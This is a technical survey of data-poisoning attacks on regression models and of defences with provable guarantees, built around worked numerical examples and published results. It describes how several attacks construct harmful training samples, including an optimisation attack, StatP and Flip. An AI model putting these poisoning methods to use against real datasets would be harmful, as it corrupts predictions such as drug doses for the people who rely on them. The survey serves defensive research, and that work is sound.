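# Data-poisoning defences for regression: what they assume about the attacker and the number of corrupted samples

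## Poisoned regression and the facts a defender lacks

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker adds false samples to a machine-learning model's training data, or alters true ones, so that the trained model predicts badly. Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Regression models instead predict a number, such as the dose of a drug or the price of a house. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, could find only one earlier paper on poisoning them. Many defences for regression now exist, a good number of them with mathematical proofs. But the proofs, and often the algorithms, require some fact about the attack or the clean data that someone defending a real dataset seldom has.

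### Least squares and one bad point

A training sample in regression has two parts: the input features x and a recorded value y that the model should learn to predict. Linear regression fits a line, or a plane when there are several features. A sample's residual is its recorded value minus the model's prediction. Least squares, the standard method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, and the average of those squares is the mean squared error (MSE). Because of the squaring, one residual of 4 adds as much to the sum as sixteen residuals of 1, so least squares will move the line a long way to reduce a single large residual.

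Least squares fits the four clean samples (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) perfectly, with a slope of 1. Suppose an attacker adds the point (4,0). The five features x then average 2 and the recorded values y average 1.2. The slope is the sum of (x − 2)(y − 1.2) divided by the sum of (x − 2)², or 2/10 = 0.2, and the intercept is 1.2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

| Sample | Prediction of the new line | Residual |
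|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (1,1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| (2,2) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (3,3) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| (4,0), poisoned | 1.6 | −1.6 |

On all five samples, the squared residuals total 16 for the old line and 6.4 for the new one, so least squares is working as intended. But on the four clean samples alone, the MSE has risen from 0 to 0.96.

The obvious defence, discarding the sample with the largest residual, can fail here because two samples tie at 1.6 and one of them, (3,3), is clean. If the defender discards (3,3), the slope drops to about −0.03 and the poisoned point's residual shrinks to 0.69, smaller than those of the clean points (0,0) and (2,2).

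A defender who knew that exactly one of the five samples was false, and that clean samples lie exactly on a line, could do much better by trying all five ways of dropping one sample. Only one of them leaves a perfect line. Both facts have to come from outside the data. If the defender believed that three of the five were false, this method would fail, because any two points lie on a line and all ten pairs would fit equally well.

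### What attackers want and what they can touch

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, distinguish two goals. A poisoning availability attack makes predictions worse overall, as the point (4,0) does. A poisoning integrity attack changes the predictions for chosen cases, such as one group of patients, and leaves the rest unchanged. A backdoor is similar to an integrity attack. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a backdoor as a hidden trigger that causes errors only when a specific pattern appears in the input. Most work on regression deals with availability attacks, which succeed when they raise the MSE on fresh clean data.

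Attackers also differ in their access to the data. Many papers assume they can add samples but not alter existing ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, justify this assumption by noting that systems constantly take in new reviews, feedback and claims, whereas changing stored records requires breaking in first. Altering a sample does more harm than adding one, because it also removes a clean sample. If the attacker had changed (3,3) to (4,0) instead of adding (4,0) as a fifth point, the slope would have been −0.03 instead of 0.2. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by whether the attacker can change only the recorded values, only the features, or both.

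### Counting poisoned samples

With n clean samples and p poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, ε = p/(n+p). The poison-to-clean ratio is α = p/n. Each follows from the other:

α = ε/(1−ε) and ε = α/(1+α).

In the five-point example, one of the five samples is poisoned, so ε is 20%. The ratio of poisoned to clean samples is one to four, so α is 25%. The difference hardly matters for small attacks (an ε of 2% is an α of 2.04%), but at an ε of 50%, α is 100%.

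Authors often use the same name or letter for both quantities. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report ε. Steinhardt and colleagues write ε for what is really α, since they add εn poisoned points to n clean ones. Müller and colleagues describe their ε as a fraction of the dataset, but their pseudocode for TRIM uses a formula that is correct only for α. TRIM, a defence by Jagielski and colleagues, repeatedly refits the model to the samples with the smallest residuals, and the pseudocode sets the number of samples kept to the size of the dataset divided by 1 + ε. If 25 of 125 samples are poisoned, α is 25% and ε is 20%. The formula keeps 100 samples if the defender enters 25%, but 104 if the defender enters 20%, and at least four of those 104 must be poisoned because only 100 samples are clean.

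Researchers disagree about how large p is in practice. Müller and colleagues studied a dataset for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, to which 59 contributors each supplied about 1.7% of the data on average. When they added 2% of poisoned samples, the median of the mean absolute error across seven regression models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by about a fifth. One of the seven, Huber regression, which penalises large residuals less steeply than least squares, was barely affected. Jagielski and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider rates above 20%, because they assume an attacker controls only a small fraction of the participants. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues disagree with that assumption because sensors often come from a few suppliers and share the same flaws, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many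 with little extra effort. Both arguments are plausible, but a defender cannot use either to determine p for a particular dataset. Müller and colleagues also point out that p may be zero, in which case a defence should at least do no damage.

### Models of contamination

To prove anything about poisoned data, one must specify exactly what the attacker may do. The oldest model in common use is Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber. Each sample comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) stresses that the model assumes nothing about Q. In regression, Q may produce strange features as well as strange response values. However, the attacker must choose Q without seeing the clean samples and cannot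 remove any of them. The number of poisoned samples is random, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that only its average is fixed, at ε times the size of the dataset.

Strong contamination lifts those restrictions. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it for n samples drawn from the clean distribution. The attacker inspects them all and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. This attacker can delete the most informative clean samples, but the number of corrupted samples now has a hard limit of εn.

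Oblivious contamination is much milder. The attacker corrupts only the recorded values, not the features x. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, write each recorded value as the true linear prediction plus an error z, which can be arbitrarily large but must be independent of x. The attacker therefore cannot deliberately pair a low value with a high x, which is how the point (4,0) did its damage. Every sample still reflects the true slope, shifted up or down by an amount unrelated to x, so accurate estimation remains possible even when most of the samples are corrupted.

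The word "oblivious" has a second meaning. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) uses it for an attacker who commits to the corruption before seeing the samples, which also makes Huber's attacker oblivious. For regression, the narrower sense is the useful one. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* that oblivious corruption of the recorded values is a special case of corruption that may depend on the features, which in turn is a special case of Huber contamination. The strong model is more general than all of these, apart from the randomness in the number of samples corrupted under Huber's model. With that exception, a guarantee against the strong attacker also covers the others, though usually with some loss of accuracy.

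### The breakdown point, and why it stops at one half

Suppose the attacker in the five-point example keeps the feature at 4 but can choose any recorded value y. The least-squares slope is then 0.2 + 0.2y. Recording y = −501 gives a slope of −100, and the attacker can produce any other slope by changing this one sample. With more clean samples, the attacker only needs a more extreme value.

The breakdown point measures this weakness as the largest share of corrupted samples at which an estimator's error stays bounded. Statisticians, including Hubert and colleagues, usually define it as the smallest fraction of samples that one must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The two definitions differ by a single sample. Under the second, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/n and the median 1/2, as *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) reports. The breakdown point is a crude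 measure. A check on the range of the data would catch −501 but pass (4,0), whose recorded value also occurs in a clean sample.

In general, no defence can guarantee an accurate fit once half the samples are poisoned. Suppose a defender receives eight samples, four on the line y = x at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four on the line y = −9x at the same values of x. Either set could be the clean one. The data are identical in both cases, so any estimator that sees only the data returns the same slope in both. The two candidate slopes are 10 apart, so in one of the cases the estimate is off by at least 5, and the attacker can make the gap as large as desired. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives the same argument in general form, noting that if half the data are fake, the fake half can be a shifted copy of the real one. If the clean share is smaller still, there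 can be more candidates. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) observes, for mean estimation, that with a clean share of γ the data can contain 1/γ well-separated clusters, any of which might be the true one.

Every way around the limit either needs outside information or gives something up. The bound of one half applies to equivariant estimators, for which adding a·x to every recorded value raises the estimated slope by a. An estimator that always returns zero is not equivariant and never breaks down. Davies and Gather point out that the same is true of least squares with its answer clipped to lie between −n and n. The bound also concerns the worst case. Davies and Gather remark that a small subset lying very close to a straight line may be findable even when 99% of the data are noise, because plain noise does not form a rival line, though an attacker can create one.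 Against that attacker, Charikar and colleagues propose either returning a short list of answers, at least one of them accurate, or, if the defender has a few verified samples, using them to choose among the candidates.

### What the defender has to supply

A defence may require knowledge of the attack method. For example, a filter for extreme values works against an attacker who plants them, but another attacker may not use extreme values. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) criticises traditional defences in general for targeting specific strategies, which means they may not work against new ones.

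Some defences also require the number of poisoned samples, or at least an upper bound on it, which the defender lacks. In *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) criticise two earlier defences, including TRIM, for needing the number of clean samples in the training set, which is equivalent to needing the number of poisoned ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that most defences against poisoned regression assume a known fraction of poisoned samples, and call this unrealistic. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) still assume in *RobustLDS* that the number of corrupt observations is known in advance when they estimate how a system evolves from one time step to the next, and they cite five earlier works that do the same.

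The assumption about the distribution of the clean data is easier to overlook because it often looks like a technicality. Weerasinghe and colleagues mention a method whose guarantee requires independent features and sub-Gaussian data, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Diakonikolas and Kane show why with a family of distributions over the real numbers, in each of which the mean occurs with probability ε and no other value ever repeats. With clean data, a defender can find the mean by waiting for a number to appear twice. A strong attacker who can change a fraction ε of the samples can replace every copy of the mean with other values, and then nothing in the data identifies the mean.

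A defence can do without one of these facts and still depend heavily on the others. For example, theorems in the strong contamination model assume nothing about the attack method, but they need a limit on ε and a well-behaved clean distribution. The claim that a defence "makes no assumptions about the attacker" is therefore narrower than it sounds, and it could rest on different kinds of evidence.

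### Proofs against all attacks, tests against some

Researchers most often support a defence by running several attacks against it and reporting the error. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the space of possible attacks is practically limitless, so a defence that succeeds against known attacks may still fail against a new one. A guarantee instead bounds the error under the worst attack that the contamination model allows. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if its assumptions hold.

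Their own experiments, on classifiers, include both kinds of evidence. One task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The defence removed any training image too far from the centre of its class, and the attacker could add poisoned samples up to 30% of the clean ones, an ε of about 23%. When the defender knew the true class centres, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and their bound for all attacks was 7%. That bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test errors are close and that removing outliers does little to the clean data. When the defender instead had to estimate the centres from the poisoned training data, as a real defender would, an attack that exploited this raised the error to 40%.

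## What provable robust regression guarantees, and under which conditions

Most guarantees for robust regression have the same form. The clean samples follow a linear model, y = x·β + noise, where β holds the true coefficients of the d features and the noise has standard deviation σ. The attacker corrupts at most a share ε of the N samples. If the clean data also meet certain conditions, then with high probability the distance between the estimated coefficients and β is at most a bound that depends on ε, σ, d and N.

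When the features have mean 0 and identity covariance (variance 1 and no correlation with each other), the MSE on fresh clean data is σ² plus the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. For example, a distance of 0.5σ gives an MSE of 1.25σ², 25% above the best possible.

### A floor that more data cannot lower

Theorists usually start from the Gaussian linear model, in which the features are independent standard normal variables and the noise is normal too. For this model under Huber contamination, Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, established the best error that any estimator can guarantee. Up to a constant factor, it is

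σ(√(d/N) + ε).

The term √(d/N) is the ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, but the term ε does not depend on N. With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, the two terms are equal at 10,000 samples. At a million samples, √(d/N) is 0.01 and ε is still 0.1.

An example with one feature and σ = 1 shows why more data cannot help. Suppose the true slope is either 0 or 0.35. Because of the noise, the two distributions of clean samples overlap by about 89%, and an attacker with an ε of 10% can hide the remaining difference. If the slope is 0, the attacker adds the kinds of sample that a slope of 0.35 would have produced more often, and if it is 0.35, the attacker does the reverse. The poisoned data then follow the same distribution in both cases, so even an infinite dataset cannot distinguish them, and any estimate is off by at least 0.175 in one of the two. Doubling the noise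 doubles the gap between slopes that the attacker can hide, which is why the error floor is σε and not just ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* that no estimator's error can go to zero under Huber contamination while ε stays fixed, although it can under oblivious contamination.

Gao's estimator reaches the optimal rate by counting every sample equally, however extreme it is. For a candidate set of coefficients and a direction u in feature space, it computes the share of samples whose residual has the same sign as u·x. At the true coefficients, about half of the clean samples meet this condition in every direction. The estimator picks the coefficients that make the lowest share over all directions as high as possible. The defender does not have to supply ε, but searching every direction is infeasible when there are many features.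 Faster algorithms come close to the same rate when the covariance of the features is known. When it is unknown, Diakonikolas and colleagues note a gap between the rate that is possible and the rate that efficient algorithms achieve.

### Trimming products

*Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) gave one of the earliest guarantees against an attacker who can corrupt both features and recorded values. It covers sparse regression, in which only k of the d coefficients are nonzero. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average over the clean samples of x_j·y, the product of feature j and the recorded value, is close to the coefficient β_j, because the other features and the noise cancel out. A single poisoned sample with a huge product can ruin this average. For each feature, the method therefore sorts the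 products by absolute size, discards the p largest, where p is the assumed number of poisoned samples, and averages the rest. It then keeps the k largest averages by absolute size as coefficients and sets the others to zero.

The proof shows what the conditions are for. Trimming may discard some clean products and leave some poisoned ones in. But for every poisoned product that survives, the defence has discarded a clean one at least as large. The total damage is therefore at most about 2p times the largest clean product. Sub-Gaussian data keep that product small, and independence makes the clean average land on β_j in the first place. With n clean samples and α = p/n, the resulting bound on the coefficient error is proportional to

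√(‖β‖² + σ²) · (√(k log d / n) + α√k log d),

where ‖β‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. Unlike σε, this does not vanish when the noise does. The method finds the right features as long as α is below roughly 1/(√k log d). For the simulation that Chen and colleagues ran, with k = 10 and d = 4,000, this comes to about 4% if one ignores constants.

Some natural alternatives do worse. Chen and colleagues prove that one corrupted sample is enough to make a broad class of convex methods, including sparse versions of Huber regression, select the wrong features. They also show that an exhaustive search for the n samples and k features with the smallest regression error can fail once α reaches about 3/(k+1).

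The defender needs only an upper bound on p, but a looser bound makes the guaranteed error larger. Chen and colleagues add that the corrupted share is "always impossible to know simply from the data".

Jagielski and colleagues tested their own implementation of the method on real data about warfarin doses, loans and house prices. They tried keeping between one and nine features and took the best result, but the MSE was still up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model. They attribute the failure to the data, which were correlated and not sub-Gaussian. They could rescale the features to equal variance, but removing the correlations would have required robust matrix inversion, which they did not attempt.

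Correlation between features can cause large errors here even without an attacker. Suppose the recorded value equals feature 1, and feature 2 is almost an exact copy of feature 1. Both averages are near 1, so the method gives each feature a coefficient of 1 and predicts twice the correct value. The theorem does not cover such data, so the result of Jagielski and colleagues does not contradict it. Their result shows that a defence with a proof can be far worse than no defence when the proof's conditions fail.

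### Keeping the smallest residuals

In 1805 Legendre, who introduced least squares, suggested rejecting observations whose errors were too large and refitting to the others. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, turned this idea into an algorithm called TORRENT and proved when it works. Their attacker sees all the data and then changes some of the recorded responses, but not the features. TORRENT fits least squares to all the samples, keeps the fraction 1 − b with the smallest absolute residuals, refits to those, and repeats. The theorem requires b, the assumed poisoning rate, to be at least the true rate ε.

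The proof tracks how much corruption remains among the samples that TORRENT keeps. Call this amount C, the square root of the sum of the squared corruptions. Let Λ be the largest spread of the features, in any direction, within any group that makes up a share b of the samples, and let λ be the smallest spread within any group that makes up a share 1 − b. With r = Λ/λ and no ordinary noise, one round of the algorithm gives

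C_new² ≤ r²C² + 2rC·C_new, and therefore C_new ≤ (1 + √2)rC.

If r is below 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41, the corruption shrinks by a constant factor in every round and the estimate converges to the exact coefficients. This condition on r means that no small group of samples may have a spread comparable to that of the rest. It must hold for every such group, because an attacker who has seen the data will corrupt the worst one.

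For Gaussian features and a large enough dataset, Bhatia and colleagues prove that the condition holds when b is below 1/65, or about 1.5%. The defender must therefore choose a value of b that is at least the true corruption rate but below 1.5%. In their experiments, a variant of TORRENT outperformed rival methods with about 40% of the recorded values corrupted, far above the rates the proof covers.

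Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2019) object in *Robust Regression via Heuristic Corruption Thresholding and Its Adaptive Estimation Variation* that users can seldom estimate either b or the upper bound that Chen and colleagues need. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) refines the approach of Bhatia and colleagues but leaves a completely parameter-free algorithm to future research.

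### Features that lie in a small subspace

Liu, Li and colleagues call the assumptions of Chen and colleagues impractical in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016), published in 2017 as *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*. They object that the variance of each feature shrinks as 1/n, which is unfair because this is only a choice of units. Their objection to independent features is sound. They replace independence with low rank, meaning that the clean features lie close to a subspace of only k dimensions. This is plausible when many features measure the same few underlying quantities.

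The attacker adds p samples to n clean ones. The defence first looks for the n samples that best fit a k-dimensional subspace. It then projects all the data onto that subspace and finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of the n smallest squared residuals. Both steps require knowing n, which is equivalent to knowing p because the defender can count the whole dataset.

Liu and colleagues also work out when no method can succeed. Suppose the features of 100 clean samples lie in a plane, but 70 of them lie on a single line. An attacker can add 30 samples in a different plane that passes through the same line. The false plane then contains 100 samples, as many as the true one, so a defender cannot tell from the data which is the true one. In general, if m is the largest number of clean samples that fit into k − 1 dimensions, recovery from noiseless data is possible only if p + m < n. In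 this example the limit is an ε of about 23%, well below one half. A defender cannot calculate this limit without knowing the clean data.

When recovery succeeds, their bound on the expected squared prediction error is proportional to σ²(1 + √(1/(1−α)))². The bound does not include the sample size and does not fall to zero even with no poisoned samples, so it is much weaker than the optimal rate. It applies to an exhaustive search, which takes exponential time. The practical version alternates between choosing samples and refitting, and may get stuck in a poor solution. On noise-free synthetic data with 400 samples, 10 to 150 of them poisoned, it still found every poisoned sample as long as the defender did not set n too high or k too low.

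### Sever: looking for a common pull

The methods of Bhatia and of Liu judge a sample by its residual. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, use its gradient instead, which describes how strongly the sample pulls on the coefficients and in which direction. For a linear model with coefficients w, the gradient of one sample is x(w·x − y), its features multiplied by its prediction error. To do much harm, poisoned samples must have large gradients that point in a similar direction, and this gives them away. The algorithm, Sever, works as follows:

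1. Fit the model to the current samples, at first the whole dataset.
2. Compute the gradient of each sample at the fitted coefficients.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each one and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Use a singular value decomposition to find the direction v along which these rows vary most.
5. Give each sample a score, the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
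6. If the scores add up to less than a threshold, stop and return the fitted coefficients.
7. Otherwise, draw a random number between zero and the highest score, remove every sample that scores at least that much, and go back to step 1.

In the five-point example from the previous section, the intercept counts as the coefficient of a feature that always equals 1. The average gradient is zero, as it always is after a least-squares fit.

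| Sample | Residual | Gradient (slope, intercept) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.05 |
| (1,1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2,2) | 0.8 | (−1.6, −0.8) | 3.1 |
| (3,3) | 1.6 | (−4.8, −1.6) | 25.6 |
| (4,0), poisoned | −1.6 | (6.4, 1.6) | 43.5 |

The samples (3,3) and (4,0) tied on residuals, but the poisoned sample, (4,0), scores much higher because it lies further out and so has more influence on the slope. If the total exceeds the threshold, step 7 always removes (4,0) and removes (3,3) with probability 25.6/43.5, or 59%. Random removal therefore discards some clean samples, but it mostly removes the samples with the highest scores.

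The theorem for Sever holds under strong contamination. It assumes that the gradients of the clean samples have a variance of at most s² in every direction, and the defender must supply s to set the threshold in step 6. With at least 90% probability, Sever then returns coefficients at which the true average gradient is at most on the order of s√ε, plus any error in the fitting itself. This bound does not depend on the number of features, whereas the error of simpler filters grows with that number.

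For linear regression, the assumption about gradients becomes an assumption about the features' fourth moments, the averages of their fourth powers. A gradient multiplies the features by the prediction error, which also depends on the features, so the gradient's variance involves their fourth powers. If these moments are bounded and the noise has variance 1, the coefficient error is of order √ε.

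An ε of 1% thus gives an error of the order of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for Gaussian data. The error is larger because a bound on the variance allows rare but influential clean samples. Suppose 1% of the clean values are 10 and the rest are 0, so that the variance is about 1 and the mean is 0.1. An attacker who replaces the 10s with zeros shifts the mean by 0.1, and the change cannot be detected from the data. This does not work as well on Gaussian data, which have too few extreme values.

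The theorem for linear regression also requires on the order of d⁵/ε² samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a drug-discovery dataset with 410 features and 3,084 training samples. At a poisoning rate of about 10%, the formula gives roughly 10¹⁵ samples, so the theorem cannot explain Sever's performance on this dataset. When they added poisoned samples equal to 10% of the clean ones, Sever's test MSE was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 on clean data.

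Diakonikolas and colleagues also used a simpler algorithm in those experiments. Instead of using the threshold and the random draw, it removed the highest-scoring samples in each of four rounds, at a share equal to half the true poisoning rate. Running the tested version therefore requires knowing the number of poisoned samples, while the version with the theorem requires s.

### Conditions that no method can avoid

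Some of these conditions are needed only for one algorithm. For example, the method of Chen and colleagues requires identity covariance, while TORRENT and Sever allow correlated features. Theorists defend other conditions by arguing that no guarantee is possible without them.

A strong attacker can erase a regression coefficient, as in Diakonikolas and Kane's example of the mean. If 1% of the patients in a medical dataset take a second drug that changes the dose they need, this attacker can replace all of them with an ε of 1%. An attacker who can only add samples can add a false patient for each of these patients, so the defender must choose between two equally common answers. A guarantee for every coefficient must therefore assume that enough clean samples carry information about each one. Bhatia and colleagues make this assumption through a condition on the spread of every large group of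 samples, and Liu and colleagues make it by limiting how many clean samples can lie in a smaller subspace.

These conditions are mathematically reasonable, but the defender cannot check them because they concern only the clean samples, and the defender sees clean and corrupted samples mixed together.

### A small share overall can be a large share locally

The same problem is worse for models that do not assume a straight line. A nonparametric method estimates the value at a query point from the samples near it, so its accuracy depends on the share of those samples that are poisoned. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (Zhao and Wan, 2024) studies an attacker who sees everything and may change the recorded values of q out of N samples. The paper's basic estimator applies the Huber loss to the samples within a distance h of the query point.

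In one of their examples, 10,000 samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and h is 0.05, so each neighbourhood contains about 1,000 samples. The attacker concentrates half of the changes around 0.25 and half around 0.75. With q = 500, or 5% of the data, the poisoned share near 0.25 is at most about 25% and the estimate stays close to the truth. With q = 2,000, only 20% of the data is changed, but the 1,000 changed samples around each point outnumber the clean ones there, and the estimated curve develops large false spikes.

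Zhao and Wan also prove a limit for all methods. Assuming that the true function has a bounded steepness, the largest error over all query points is at least of the order

(q/N)^(1/(d+1)) + N^(−1/(d+2)).

A rough argument explains the term with q. The attacker wants to hide a bump of height r in the true function. Because the function's steepness is limited, the bump must be about r wide in each of the d dimensions, so it covers about N·r^d samples. The noise blurs a small bump, so the attacker only has to change a share of them proportional to r. That takes about N·r^(d+1) changes, and setting this equal to q gives the formula. If the attacker changes 1% of the samples, the term is 0.1 for one feature but about 0.4 for four. Under the Gaussian linear model, the corresponding term would be 0.01 for any number of features.

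These guarantees also depend on the clean data. Zhao and Wan assume that clean samples are reasonably common everywhere, because otherwise the attacker could target regions where they are rare, and there would be no useful limit on the largest error. They also assume that extreme noise is rare, since widely scattered clean values are harder to tell apart from poisoned ones. To remove the spikes, they replace the estimated curve with the closest curve within the steepness limit, so that reliable estimates correct bad ones nearby. This brings the average squared error close to the best possible, but the defender must know how steep the true function can be.

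Even a defender who knows q exactly does not know how the attacker has distributed the changes. Zhao and Wan point out that this is a problem for a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values in every neighbourhood, because the poisoned share varies from place to place. A larger neighbourhood size h protects against concentrated attacks by bringing in more clean samples, but it also blurs the curve everywhere else. The value of h that minimises the largest error depends on the poisoning rate q/N.

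## How the attacker's knowledge changes what can be guaranteed

An attacker who knows more about a dataset can place false samples where they do more harm. Security researchers describe this knowledge by listing what the attacker can access: the training data, the model and perhaps the defence. Statisticians instead specify what the corruption may depend on, such as the features of a sample or the contents of the whole dataset. A defender who confuses these two descriptions may rely on a guarantee that does not apply.

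### Three attacks and what they require

Jagielski and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained coefficients. Their black-box attacker also knows the features and the learning algorithm, but not the training data or the coefficients. This attacker can collect a similar dataset, known as substitute data, and train a model on it.

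Their optimisation attack is meant for the white-box attacker, who starts by copying random training samples and moving the copies' response values to the opposite side of the permitted range. For each copy, the attacker calculates how a small change to it would alter the refitted model, and how much that would raise the error on clean data. The attacker then shifts the copy in the most harmful direction, refits the model and repeats the process until the error stops rising. Earlier attacks of this kind targeted classifiers and adjusted only the features. In regression, the attacker can also adjust the response value.

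The attack raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times the clean model's. On the warfarin data, with a poisoning rate of 20%, it changed the dose predicted by LASSO, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, by at least 139% for half the patients. Extra data made the attack more damaging on house prices, where LASSO's MSE rose to 0.369 when the attacker measured the damage on a separate clean dataset, compared with 0.052 when the attacker measured it on the training data.

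StatP, the second attack by Jagielski and colleagues, requires only the mean and covariance of the training data and query access to the trained model. The attacker draws random samples with that mean and covariance and rounds each feature to its minimum or maximum. The attacker then queries the model on each sample and sets the response to whichever end of its range is further from the prediction. StatP took about a tenth of a second on the house data, while the optimisation attack took more than five minutes. StatP usually did less damage, although it beat the optimisation attack by 11% in one case.

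Müller and colleagues object that an attacker may not be able to query the trained model. They also found that StatP hardly affects nonlinear models. With 10% poisoned samples, the MSE of a neural network rose from 0.051 to 0.055. They attribute this to real samples rarely having all their features at the extremes, which lets a flexible model fit the poisoned samples there without changing its predictions elsewhere.

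Their own attack, Flip, avoids this problem by using realistic features. The attacker needs substitute data and the range of plausible recorded values, but no knowledge of the model. The attacker picks the substitute samples whose recorded values are closest to one end of the range, keeps their features and changes their recorded values to the other end. For example, the record of a patient who needs a very high dose becomes a false record with the same characteristics and a very low dose. The false sample contradicts real samples with similar features, so a flexible model cannot easily fit both.

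Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets and seven regression models. Adding 4% poisoned samples doubled the MSE of most models. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, both of which limit the influence of large residuals.

### How well attacks transfer

Jagielski and colleagues also measured how much less damage an attacker does when working from substitute data. They designed poisoned samples on one dataset, added them to another from the same source, and divided the resulting MSE by the MSE of the original attack. A ratio of 1 means knowing the real training data made no difference. The table gives averages over five runs for LASSO and ridge regression, which also penalises large coefficients.

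| Dataset | Optimisation attack, LASSO | Optimisation attack, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin doses | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| House prices | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Having less knowledge reduced the attacker's damage by more than about 11% in only one of the twelve cases, which Jagielski and colleagues leave unexplained. In seven cases, the attacker with less knowledge did more damage. Chance may account for some of this, but it can also happen because the optimisation attack improves its samples step by step and can stop at a set that is not the most damaging, even when the attacker has full access.

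These results probably overstate the black-box attacker's effectiveness somewhat. Müller and colleagues, for example, took a random quarter of each dataset as substitute data, so it followed the same distribution as the training data. An attacker who has to collect data elsewhere may get a poorer match. However, assuming a close match is reasonable for the warfarin dataset, since every contributor has genuine patient records of the right kind.

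### Little access does not mean oblivious corruption

Under oblivious contamination, errors in the recorded values are independent of the features. An attacker can break this independence without seeing the training data or knowing the model. The Flip attack does so by assigning low values to features that normally go with high ones, and high values to features that normally go with low ones. The attacker needs only a rough idea of how the features relate to the values, which anyone who contributes data on the subject is likely to have.

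Oblivious contamination describes accidents better than attacks. A faulty instrument may add huge errors to its readings, but usually without regard to the sample's other features. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas and colleagues remark that the oblivious model has quite restricted practical implications.

### Why an oblivious majority is survivable

Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x, x is equally likely to be positive or negative, and an attacker adds 100 to most of the recorded y values. A corrupted sample with x = 1 then has y = 102, so its ratio y/x is 102, which is 100 above the true slope. A corrupted sample with x = −1 has y = 98, so its ratio is −98, which is 100 below the true slope. If the errors don't depend on x, about as many ratios fall above 2 as below it, and the median of all the ratios stays close to 2 however many samples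 are corrupted.

An attacker who sees x can add 100 when x is positive and subtract 100 when it is negative. Every corrupted ratio y/x is then 102, and so is the median once more than half of the samples are corrupted. No other estimator can do better in general, because the corrupted samples lie on a different line through the origin, y = 102x. An oblivious attacker cannot create a different slope, because adding the same constant to every corrupted value only produces a line parallel to the true one.

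d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, use this median argument to explain why some standard methods survive a corrupted majority. They prove that for independent standard normal features, Huber regression has an error of the order of

σ√(d/N) / (1 − ε),

provided that N is at least a constant times d/(1 − ε)². No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The error goes to zero as the dataset grows, even if 99% of the samples are corrupted, and the defender does not have to supply ε.

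Tolerating this much corruption requires a great deal of data. The effective sample size scales with (1 − ε)², so a million samples of which 99% are corrupted give only about as much accuracy as 100 clean ones, even though 10,000 of the million are clean. The defender does not know which samples are clean, and the errors in the other 990,000 act as noise around the median.

For non-Gaussian features, d'Orsi and colleagues require that no small group of samples account for nearly all the variation in any direction, and they show that some such condition is unavoidable. Suppose only five patients in a dataset take a certain drug, and each record independently has a 99% chance of being corrupted. There is then a 95% chance that all five records are corrupted, which would leave no usable information about the drug's effect even though nobody targeted those patients.

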